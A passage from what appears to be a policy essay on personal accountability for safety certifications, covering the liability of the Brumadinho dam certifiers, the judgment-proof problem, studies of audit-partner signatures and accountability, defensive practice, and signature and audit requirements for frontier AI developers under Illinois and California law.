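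They would still have to connect the signature with the deaths. They argue that without a certificate there would have been evacuations, public warnings and restrictions on the mine. This argument is stronger than the Angrois prosecutors' because, by Namba's own account, a refusal to certify should have stopped work. TÜV SÜD could reply that stopping the mine would not have strengthened the dam, or that Vale would have found another certifier. The first reply may not help much, since stopping work would have left far fewer people in the canteen.

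At hearings in May 2026, the court said it would take evidence from a technical expert and from TÜV SÜD's staff. Nascimento (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, that the engineers who certified the dam would testify in Munich.

Vale has paid far more than any certifier. In 2021 it agreed to a settlement with the state authorities worth 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion. In 2023 it paid $55.9 million to settle claims by the US securities regulator that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams, partly by relying on the stability declarations. Brazilian officials proposed fining TÜV SÜD companies under an anti-corruption law that also covers obstructing inspectors. According to AGU, the proposed fines were about 20.5 million reais for a German company in the group and 182,000 reais for the Brazilian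 subsidiary whose engineers had signed the declarations. The subsidiary objected that nobody had accused it of bribery and that it had not given the regulator false information.

### What stands between the signer and the bill

Claimants usually sue the signer's employer rather than the signer, but that protects the signer only as long as the employer survives. In *Merrett v. Babb* (2001), an English surveyor signed a house valuation for a mortgage lender but missed signs of structural trouble. His firm's owner later went bankrupt, and the firm's insurance ended. The buyer sued the surveyor, who no longer worked there. The Court of Appeal held by two to one that he had personally owed her a duty, and he had to pay £14,500 himself.

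The insurance did not cover Babb because professional indemnity policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is running, whenever the mistake happened. A bridge can outlast the firm that designed it by decades, so a retired signer needs somebody to keep buying cover. Insurers also commonly exclude dishonesty and criminal fines. If a court decided that an engineer had knowingly signed a false declaration, the insurer could refuse to pay when the claims were largest.

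Indemnities fill some of these gaps, but they depend on the company's ability to pay and generally cannot legally cover a person's own fraud or criminal punishment. A liability cap in the firm's contract binds the client who agreed to it, but not a third party who never saw the contract.

Public immunity protects government engineers more than private signers, and FAA designees have none. Classification societies have tried to claim it. When the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people, relatives sued Rina, the Italian society that had certified the ship on Panama's behalf. Rina argued that it shared Panama's immunity from foreign courts. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that checking a ship against technical rules does not normally involve exercising public power, so immunity does not necessarily prevent an Italian court from hearing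 the case.

Suppose all the other protections fail, and a structure that one engineer certified causes $1 billion of harm. She has a $5 million insurance policy and $1 million of her own. Together they can pay

($5 million + $1 million) ÷ $1,000 million = 0.6 percent.

The victims must seek the other $994 million from other sources. The 0.6 percent figure is optimistic, since legal costs may come out of the policy and bankruptcy law may let her keep part of her home or pension.

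### Why damages deter too little

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a judgment *judgment-proof*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed how this affects the care people take. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of precautions plus the probability of an accident times the harm it would do. A person deciding how careful to be makes the same calculation, but counts the harm only up to the value of what they own, because others bear the rest.

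Say the engineer could do one more analysis before signing. It would cost her $20,000 in unpaid time and lower the chance of the $1 billion collapse from 10 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. The figures are invented. If she had to pay for any collapse, whether or not she was careful, the reduction of 6 in 10,000 would be worth:

| Whose money is at stake | Most they can lose | Expected saving from the analysis |
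|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $1 billion | $600,000 |
| The engineer's and her insurer's | $6 million | $3,600 |
| The engineer's alone | $1 million | $600 |

The analysis is well worth the money for society, but she would lose money by paying for it unless she had assets of at least about $33 million.

Negligence law does somewhat better, as Shavell showed, because an engineer who meets the standard of care owes nothing. If the standard requires the analysis, doing it removes her whole exposure of 10 in 10,000, which is worth $1,000 to her. That is still far less than $20,000, but she would now need only $20 million in assets to reach that amount. Insurance can help if the insurer checks her work or charges careless engineers more. If it does neither, she has even less reason to be careful with the first $5 million. Her employer has more to lose and can insist on the analysis, which is a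 good reason to make employers liable, although a small subsidiary can be judgment-proof too.

This assumes she cares only about money, which is unfair to most engineers. But raising the damages from $1 billion to $10 billion would give her no further financial reason to take care, because she could not pay either sum.

A signer cannot insure her licence or pass its loss to her employer, and it is worth a lot even if she has no savings. If losing it would cost her $60,000 a year for 20 years, the total is $1.2 million, ignoring interest. More importantly, a board can act before a collapse. If it inspected sealed work and caught one careless signature in 50, skipping the analysis would cost her $24,000 on average, so she would do the analysis. If the board acted only after disasters, that average would fall to $1,200. The risk of losing a licence therefore deters carelessness well only if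 somebody checks the work, and the Missouri and Florida boards seem to learn of bad seals mostly from complaints.

The threat of prison also deters people regardless of their wealth. Shavell's case for such penalties is strongest where the harm far exceeds the offender's wealth and offenders often escape detection, and both conditions fit a signer who doesn't check. But a homicide prosecution requires a death, and more than seven years after the deaths at Brumadinho, the prosecutions there have not produced a verdict. Prosecutors could bring a charge of knowingly signing a false certificate sooner, since it doesn't require a collapse, and it would not apply to a signer who checked carefully and was wrong. If careful signers also faced prison for their mistakes, competent people might refuse to sign.

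## Whether naming the signer improves the judgment

Shavell's model predicts that people take more care when they have more to lose. This is hard to test among people who sign off on bridges or aircraft, because regulators rarely require a signature for some projects but not for similar ones. Financial auditing comes closest to an experiment, because thousands of companies publish audited accounts every year and several countries have begun to name the accountant in charge.

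### Auditors who sign in their own names

The *engagement partner* is the senior accountant who leads an audit. British partners used to sign audit reports only in the name of their firm. The Companies Act 2006 required them to sign in their own names too, starting with financial years that ended in April 2009.

Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so they infer it from the accounts. One measure is *abnormal accruals*. Accruals are adjustments to profit, and some depend on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. Researchers estimate how large these adjustments would normally be for a similar company, and treat a large difference as a sign that managers may have manipulated the profit. A good auditor should challenge such manipulation, so smaller differences suggest better audits.

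Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the first year of the British rule. Abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies met an earnings threshold, which can also be a sign of manipulation. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they express reservations about the accounts, and charged higher fees. The results generally held when British companies were compared with matched companies in the United States and other European countries. Relative to comparison companies, abnormal accruals fell by 0.041, or about 4 percent of a company's assets, which is a large effect to attribute to a signature.

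The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, considered a similar rule in 2009. It argued that "the act of signing itself" would affect partners psychologically. The large accounting firms objected that partners already had every reason to be careful, and that fear of lawsuits would make them do unnecessary work. The PCAOB eventually adopted a weaker rule. For audit reports issued since 31 January 2017, the firm must name the partner on a separate form within 35 days after the report first appears in a regulatory filing. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name.

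*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees both rose in the rule's first year. But it compared that year only with the one before, so other changes between the two years could explain the difference. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019), which used samples of 2,203 to 3,226 companies, also found some improvement in a simple before-and-after comparison. It then added two comparison groups: companies that had already identified their audit partners at shareholder meetings, and companies whose auditors had signed in the seven months before the rule began.

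Most of the improvement disappeared when measured against the comparison groups, with eight of nine measures of quality showing no significant change. On the ninth, companies became quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings than good news. Fees rose by about 4 percent relative to the first comparison group, but not relative to the second.

A study that is too small can miss a real effect, so the range of effects consistent with the data also matters. With the first comparison group, that range ran from a fall of 0.019 in abnormal accruals to a rise of 0.014. Even a fall of 0.019 would be less than half the British estimate. Cunningham and colleagues did find lower abnormal accruals at some companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, where a partner worried about liability would look hardest. But they tested so many combinations that chance could have produced a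 few such results.

### Why the British and American results differ

The American rule required less than the British one. A British partner signs the document that investors read, while an American partner is named on a separate form. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) reports that early studies found no significant market reaction when these forms appeared. American partners also already faced greater legal risk, because the PCAOB could punish them personally and American shareholders could bring class actions, which British law did not allow.

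The Dutch experience counts against both explanations. Dutch partners also had to start signing their own names, and Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) considered the Dutch legal system similar to Britain's. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, they compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and with British audits, and detected no substantial improvement.

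Timing may explain more, because the first British signatures came during the financial crisis, when auditors had unusual reasons to be wary. The Companies Act also made it a crime for an auditor to knowingly or recklessly include misleading statements in an audit report. This offence and the signature requirement took effect together, so a comparison with other countries cannot separate their effects. The Act specified that being named would not add to a partner's civil liability, so any effect of the signature itself must have come from something else, such as reputation or conscience.

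The results also depend on which companies the British ones are compared with. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compares them with companies in four European markets that had introduced the signature earlier. It finds that abnormal accruals rose after the British rule, the opposite of Carcello and Li's result. It concludes that companies used the signature as a symbol of good behaviour while continuing to manipulate their earnings, though published accounts cannot reveal their motives. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (2017) also uses European countries with earlier signature rules as its comparison, but it finds that more analysts followed British companies after the rule and that the analysts' forecast errors fell.

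Naming one person could even make audits worse. When a report carries only the firm's name, one partner's failure embarrasses all the others, so they have an incentive to check each other's work. *What's in a Name?* (Basu and Shekhar, 2022) shows in a theoretical model that naming the partner weakens this incentive and may lower audit quality. In another model, from *Audit Partner Identification* (Deng, Kim and Ye), partners cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers.

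These studies give a regulator little reason to expect that naming the signer will by itself improve the judgment much when the signer already answers to an employer, an inspector and the courts.

### Executives who certify the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. Knowingly certifying a false report is punishable by up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if done wilfully.

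That summer, the US securities regulator also ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices did not react, which suggests that investors did not think the oaths revealed anything new. Executives may still have checked their figures more carefully, since share prices are evidence only of what investors believed.

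Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* that manipulation through accruals increased from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and then fell. But real manipulation, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target, rose after the Act. An executive who does this can honestly certify the accounts, because they accurately record what the company did, even though it harmed the company.

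The certificates were not the only possible cause of the fall in accruals or of what replaced them. The same Act created the PCAOB and required audits of internal controls, and executives had just watched Enron's auditor collapse. The substitution is still a warning to anyone designing a safety certificate that people under pressure may clean up what the signature covers and move the risk to something it doesn't cover.

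### When answering for a judgment improves it

Psychologists can do what accounting researchers cannot, and decide at random who has to justify a judgment. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed these experiments. They concluded that people think hardest and most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience that:

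- has views they do not know;
- wants an accurate answer;
- cares about how they reached it, not about a particular conclusion;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Few workplaces meet all these conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) reports an experiment in which people who knew what their audience thought tended to shift towards its view, which saved them from having to think the issue through. Those who did not know tried to anticipate objections, and their reasoning became more complex. People who had already committed to a position spent their effort defending it.

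Safety signers often work in conditions that produce conformity or defensiveness. Makoto Namba, one of the engineers who assessed the Brumadinho dam, knew which answer the mine's owner wanted. By the time a technician questioned the Hyatt's new rod arrangement, Daniel Duncan had already assured an architect that it was sound, which may have made him less willing to do the calculation. A signature at the end of a project comes too late to prevent either problem. Telling signers at the start that a panel of competent strangers will question their reasoning would be better.

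Most participants in these experiments were not professionals with a client to please. *Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to favour whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. But in an experiment described by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, professional regulators who felt accountable recalled information more accurately and did not give extra weight to what they had read last. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, also gives a more optimistic account than Tetlock does and reports many desirable effects.

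### Answering for the method or for the result

A signer can answer for following a good method or for being right. Psychologists call these *process accountability* and *outcome accountability*, and for years most of them preferred the first. People who answer only for results may become anxious and cling to failing decisions, and a good decision can turn out badly by chance.

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people combined several clues into one judgment. Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability when each clue counted separately, but not in harder tasks where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Safety problems are often of this harder kind. At the Hyatt, the loads on the rods looked fine until someone considered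 how the two walkways were connected.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger test. For ten months, 1,850 volunteers, most of them highly educated, forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, for the quality of their reasoning, or for both equally. The reasoning score combined other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations with measures of habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often.

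The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Someone who gives a 75 percent chance to an event that then happens scores

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

Someone who always gives each of two possible outcomes a 50 percent chance scores 0.5. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group before scoring them:

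| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and reasoning equally | 0.297 |
| Reasoning | 0.330 |

In a separate comparison, forecasters held accountable for accuracy scored 0.282 and those not held accountable for anything scored 0.411. This is the biggest difference in the study but also the least reliable, because the groups were not well matched. The second group also received no feedback, so it had less chance to learn from its mistakes.

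Making forecasters answer for their reasoning had a different benefit, in that their explanations did more to improve readers' accuracy. A safety assessor's report also has to improve its readers' judgment, since someone else usually makes the decision. This favours judging assessors on their reasoning and, where results exist, on their results too.

For most safety claims, the outcome is weak evidence of how good the signer's judgment was. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) notes that people naturally judge decisions by how they turn out, as when a company judges a hiring decision by how well the new employee performs. Most unsafe bridges stay up for years, so nearly every careless safety certificate would look good by that standard.

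### The signature at the top of the form

Signing may make people more honest even without an audience. Shu, Mazar and colleagues claimed in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (2012) that people told the truth more often if they signed a declaration of honesty before filling in a form rather than after. Their explanation was that signing first made people think about ethics before they answered. Moving a signature line costs nothing, and several government agencies adopted the practice.

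The most striking evidence came from a car insurer. Customers reported their odometer readings and had a reason to understate them, because people who drive more pay higher premiums. According to Collins's *A default of disbelief*, customers who signed at the top reported 10.25 percent more driving, or about 2,428 extra miles per car.

In 2020 the original team and two new colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). They found no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 participants, or in a large, direct repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments, whose method they registered in advance.

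The following summer, the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The reported mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 and stopped abruptly there, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around typical distances. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021 (Mazar, 2023, *Living #100*).

The retraction removes the evidence that a signature's position matters. The central comparison was between two groups that both signed, so its failure is little evidence about signing versus not signing. Other laboratory experiments have found that explicit honesty pledges reduce cheating, though a signature alone seems to have little effect. These experiments measured whether people lied about facts they already knew. Reminding an honest engineer of her ethics will not help her find a weak joint she has missed.

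### Defensive practice

Accountability can also lead to *defensive practice*, in which professionals choose what will protect them from blame over what will help the patient, client or public. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) describes the same danger in government, where attempts to hold officials accountable for their decisions can make those decisions worse.

The best measurements come from medicine, where doctors may order extra tests in case a patient sues. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that passed laws directly reducing doctors' liability, such as limits on damages, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 percent relative to other states. Deaths and complications did not change substantially.

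*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares the treatment of patients who could sue their doctors with that of patients who could not. Active-duty American soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment at military hospitals, but their families could, and so could soldiers treated at civilian hospitals. When a military hospital closed, soldiers nearby had to move to civilian care, where they could sue. The results suggest that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Patients who could sue received extra care, including more diagnostic tests.

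*Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited* (Paik, Black and Hyman, 2017), however, found that later limits on damages did not reduce the government's spending on hospital care for the elderly, and that spending on doctors' services rose. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states limited damages. Liability therefore seems to lead to some wasted tests but also to some real care in preventing injuries. The 5 percent figure is a reasonable estimate of the waste in one setting, but it does not justify removing liability altogether.

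A defensive safety assessor would not order blood tests, but she could protect herself in similar ways. The invented railway that wants to automate its level crossing might meet these:

| Defensive move | What it protects | What would help the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Add a caveat: "We accept no responsibility for conditions we did not consider." | The assessor, whatever goes wrong | "Nobody has tested the radar in heavy snow." |
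| Narrow the scope to the barrier motors, which follow a familiar standard. | The assessor, if the radar fails | Bring in a radar specialist, or state prominently that nobody has reviewed the radar. |
| Demand signed forms for tests that the barriers have already passed. | The assessor's file | Ask for one new test in snow. |

A caveat is useful when it tells the reader what to check or which conditions to avoid. An expert who knows nothing about radar should say so, as Alabama requires of its engineers. Defensive caveats are general enough to fit any project, which is probably why National Highways forbids general disclaimers on its construction certificates.

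Delay is another defensive move, and the hardest to detect. If the new barriers would be safer than the tired staff they replace, every month of unnecessary review keeps the more dangerous crossing in use. But people may well blame the assessor for an accident at the new crossing, while nobody will blame her for one at the old. A system that punishes only wrong approvals will encourage her to wait. It may also discourage competent people from taking the job.

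### From accounts and clinics to rare disasters

Accounting researchers can compare thousands of audits, and errors in accounts often come to light within a few years. Nobody could measure the effect of signatures on disasters this way. In the earlier example, the engineer's extra analysis lowered the chance of a collapse from 10 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Even if requiring a named signature produced this whole improvement, a study would need about 30,000 projects with named signers and 30,000 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance. The lack of proof that signatures prevent disasters is therefore weak evidence that they do not.

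The audit and medical studies also measure the effect of slightly increasing or reducing accountability for people who already had some. Military doctors whose patients could not sue still had a licence and a commanding officer, and American audit partners already faced inspections before their names went on a form. A personal signature might change behaviour more in a new field with no licensing board and few inspections, although the experiments suggest that it could make people conform as easily as it could make them more careful.

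The trade-off with cost also differs. Extra tests that barely help the average heart patient are a poor use of money, but the engineer's extra analysis would be worth far more to society than it cost. Some over-caution would be worth the expense if it led signers to examine the joints that the Miami reviewer skipped, but not if it only produced longer disclaimers, because the public would then pay more for the same bridge.

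A regulator could test which of these happens without waiting for a disaster. It could plant errors in a safety case, give the case to a group of assessors, and tell a randomly chosen half, before they start, that they must sign their reports and defend them to a panel they have never met. It could then compare how many errors each half found and how many caveats each half added. This would distinguish care from self-protection, at least for the kinds of mistakes that experts already know about.

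## Who signs for frontier AI safety today

Neither Illinois nor California requires anyone to sign that a frontier AI model is safe. The closest requirement is in Illinois, where from 2028 a lead auditor must sign to certify the results of a compliance audit. The company that built a model decides whether it is safe enough to release, under a policy the company wrote itself.

### The Illinois audit

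Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Its heaviest duties apply to *large frontier developers*, which are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

From 1 January 2028, each qualifying company must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. A company that first qualifies after that date gets 90 days before the duty begins. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes this as the first such requirement in the United States.

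The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the results. The Act does not limit how many years a firm can audit the same developer, and it has no rule about auditors who later work for a company they audited.

Under the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's report must contain:

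- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior people the job of complying and the power to do it;
- a list of the personnel involved in the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its personnel have;
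- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
- "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit".

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. These exceptions would rarely cover a lead auditor's name, so the public should normally be able to see who signed.

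### What the lead auditor certifies

The audit covers "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10 of the Act, which deals mainly with the developer's *frontier AI framework*, its written protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The rules on reporting safety incidents, protecting whistleblowers and registering with the state are in other sections, so the lead auditor's signature covers them only where the developer's framework does. Latham & Watkins describe the audit more broadly, as a check on whether the developer has complied with the Act.

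Section 10 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and sets thresholds for them, what protections it applies and how it reviews all this before releasing a model. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds, so a developer can choose a lenient one, stay below it and pass the audit.

Suppose an invented developer has promised in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help somebody make a biological weapon, and to add stronger filters to any model that scores above a stated level. The auditor might find any of the following:

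| What the auditor finds | What it means for the certified results |
|---|---|
| The developer ran every test, and each model scored below the threshold. | The developer complied, even if the auditor thinks the threshold is far too high. |
| The developer released one of its four models before the tests had finished. | This is a deviation, which the auditor must describe and explain. |
| The developer told the public that its filters stop "nearly all" dangerous requests, but its own tests put the figure at 60 percent. | The developer may have broken the rule against misleading statements. |
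| The developer reported a safety incident a week late. | This falls outside the audit unless the framework promised prompt reporting. |

The first two findings concern procedure. They resemble an examiner's certificate that builders followed the quality-control rules, which does not vouch for the concrete.

The third is different because Section 10 also forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The auditor has to audit compliance with this prohibition too. A lead auditor who certifies that a developer complied is therefore arguably certifying that its public claims about catastrophic risk were either accurate or reasonable. She would have to form an opinion about the evidence behind the claims, much as a court applying *Omnicare*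 would, and could not just compare documents with a checklist.

It is uncertain how thoroughly auditors will apply this requirement. A cautious auditor could read it narrowly, check only that somebody at the company had reviewed each statement, and describe that method in the report. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but identifies none for claims about frontier models.

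The Act also requires less of the lead auditor personally than Alabama requires of an engineer who signs beside a seal. The audit firm needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Nobody has to hold a licence, and the lead auditor need not be one of the technical experts. Because the Act has no equivalent of responsible charge, a partner in an accounting firm could sign for the work of specialists hired for that audit.

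Auditors may also find it hard to show later that they were careful. They have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. But the developer may require them to read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are sensible precautions against theft of a valuable model, but they mean that a lead auditor who is asked to defend her signature three years later may no longer have her working papers, while the developer still has its own.

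Finally, the audit happens once a year, and the Act does not make a developer hold back a model until the auditor has reported. A model could come out in February and have millions of users before an auditor looks at how the developer tested it. The lead auditor therefore has much less power than the engineers who sign for a footbridge or the Boeing employees who sign for an aircraft. If she won't sign, the developer risks a penalty for not having had a proper audit, but it can keep selling the model.

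### Who can penalise or sue the auditor

The Act's penalties apply to developers. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include making a misleading statement, failing to have an audit and failing to follow the developer's own framework. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, these maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers they are much smaller fractions.

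The Act sets no penalty for auditors. If a lead auditor signed a report without doing the work, the attorney general could argue that no independent audit had taken place, but would have to bring that claim against the developer.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue merely because somebody broke it. But the Act's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, and it leaves existing rights and remedies alone. The ordinary routes to a signer therefore remain open:

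| Who might act | Under the Illinois Act | Under other law |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Can seek penalties from the developer | Keeps any existing powers, for example against fraud |
| Developer | Has no claim against the auditor | Can sue the audit firm for breach of contract |
| Injured person | Has no claim | Can sue the auditor for negligence, if a court finds a duty of care |
| Licensing board | Has no role | Can discipline a lead auditor who happens to hold a licence, such as an accountant |

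The injured person's claim would be difficult to win. To establish a duty of care, she could compare herself to the passenger in *Perrett v. Collins*, because the audit exists to protect the public. The auditor could reply that he checked compliance with a framework, not the safety of a model, and that a duty to everyone a model might harm would create the open-ended liability that Judge Cardozo feared.

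Causation may be even harder to prove. The claimants in the Brumadinho case can argue that the mine would have had to stop work without a certificate. Someone harmed by an AI model could not argue this about an Illinois audit, because the developer could have kept the model on sale whatever the auditor found. She would have to show that an honest report would have led the developer or the attorney general to take action that prevented the harm. The Spanish prosecutors failed on a similar point, though a civil court would require less certainty.

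The attorney general may not see everything the auditor saw, because the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the report. Officials who ask for access to the report receive it subject to the same permitted redactions. This might make it hard for them to tell whether the lead auditor had good grounds for signing.

An Illinois developer may also be able to leave this system. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if it is "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois Act or stricter, and a developer can then comply with that instead. The substitute must include independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which would bring the auditor closer to judging safety itself. The Act does not specify whether an audit without a lead auditor's signature would count as equivalent.

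### California registers auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The laws regulate the people who offer audits, but neither requires a frontier developer to have one.

The first, AB 1405, sets up a public registry by January 2029. After that, only those who have registered may sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the auditor to give the client a report with a signed and dated statement "that the audit was conducted in accordance with the requirements of this chapter".

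This signature certifies even less than the one in Illinois, because it covers how the auditor did the audit but not the results. The law defines an AI auditor as "a person, partnership, or corporation", so a firm can sign in its own name, as British audit firms did before 2009.

In other respects the California law is stricter. A registered auditor must:

- describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that went unassessed and any important gaps in access or evidence;
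- keep the documents that support the results for at least ten years;
- not assign anyone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous twelve months;
- not audit its own work.

The first of these would have forced the reviewer of the Miami footbridge to reveal that nobody had analysed the joints. The second could conflict with a developer's security rules. If a firm audits one developer for both states, California would require it to keep papers that Illinois lets the developer stop it from keeping, so the contract would need to say who stores them.

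Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The state agency that runs the registry keeps these reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the violation.

Removal would be a serious penalty for a firm, because it could no longer do this work in California. It might matter much less to the person who ran the audit, since the registration may belong to the firm and the statute does not stop that person from joining another registered firm. An accountant who ran an equally careless audit could face a much heavier penalty. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own powers and could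 take away the licence that the accountant needs for all their other work.

The second law, SB 813, concerns *independent verification organisations*, auditors that the state recognises as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them. Their work would come closer than a compliance audit to judging whether a model is safe. But the scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) does not require anyone to sign an assessment. An organisation that misrepresents something in an audit report could lose its designation.

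SB 813 also provides that, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the state's recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show a jury a favourable audit, and the jury can still decide that the developer was careless.

An older law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith that Illinois later adopted. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The duty belongs to the company, so an employee who drafts a misleading safety report and an executive who approves it face no penalty under this rule.

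### Earlier drafts asked more of individuals

Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual compliance statement and describe how they had checked that the company complied. An earlier version would have made officers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but the bill's supporters removed that threat before the final vote and relied on civil penalties.

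SB 1047 would also have required annual audits with a lead auditor's signature, much like the one in Illinois, and would have forbidden auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. Illinois kept the signature but not the prohibition. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so his veto was not a judgement on personal signatures. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he then convened a working group to develop a policy framework for regulating frontier models. SB 53, which followed, does not require an audit.

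New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. An early version required independent audits, but legislators dropped the requirement. Latham & Watkins confirm that the final act does not require them.

California's auditor registry bill also lost requirements on individual auditors as it moved through the legislature. A draft analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee called for a statement "signed and dated by each auditor" and prohibited knowing misrepresentations. Neither provision is in the enacted text. The draft also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the final law bars them only during the audit. An auditor can therefore negotiate for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends, and will know this when deciding what to write.

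SB 813 became less favourable to developers as it was redrafted. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. Another version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either version would have made the certifier's opinion far more valuable to developers, and an injured person who could not recover from the developer would have had more reason to sue the certifier. The final law makes an audit only one piece of evidence, which reduces the reward for a lenient opinion and the pressure to give one.

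### Bills now before lawmakers

California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, is the strongest current proposal for putting outside experts inside AI companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026. The bill would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. Companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research would also have to admit embedded evaluators.

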